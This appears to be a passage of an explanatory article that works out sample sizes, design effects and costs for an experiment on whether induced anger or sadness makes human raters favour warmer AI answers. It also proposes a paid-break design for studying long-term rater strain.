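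The number of raters needed depends on the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. If neutral raters choose the warm answer half the time, each group needs about 1,560 independent labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55% at the usual 5% significance threshold. But labels from the same rater are not independent. If their correlation is 0.1 and each rater gives 20 labels, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so each group needs about 4,500 labels from about 226 raters.

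| Rise in warm answers chosen | Independent labels per group | Labels at 20 per rater | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 28,400 | 1,420 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 4,500 | 226 |
| 50% to 65% | 170 | 490 | 25 |

Longer sessions would only slightly reduce the number of raters needed. With 100 labels each, a group would still need about 170 people to detect the five-point rise, and their anger would probably fade long before they finished.

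The 15-point shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use as an illustration would be easy to detect. With 226 raters per group, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a result near zero would rule out a shift close to 15 points. It would not rule out a shift of one or two points, which could still matter when two answers are nearly tied.

Comparing both the anger and sadness groups with the neutral group requires a stricter threshold of 2.5% for each test, which raises the number of raters needed to about 275 per group, or 825 in all. De Langis and colleagues paid people $3 for ten comparisons. At that rate, each rater's 20 comparisons would bring the total to about $5,000, before fees and the second task. A large AI company could easily afford this.

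The same design could test whether naming the source of a feeling reduces its effect on raters' judgments. Half of the angry group and half of the neutral group would read a message saying that the writing exercise might affect their judgments. If the message completely removed a five-point effect of anger, the researchers would need about 450 raters in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting this.

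Writing about an argument for ten minutes can't reproduce the strain of labeling violent text for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments that put raters under stress, but warn that these would need ethical review because they could retraumatize people. A safer way to study long-term strain would be to follow raters who already do distressing work and randomly assign some to start a paid break earlier than others. Researchers could then compare how the two groups judge the same saved AI answers when only one group has had its break.
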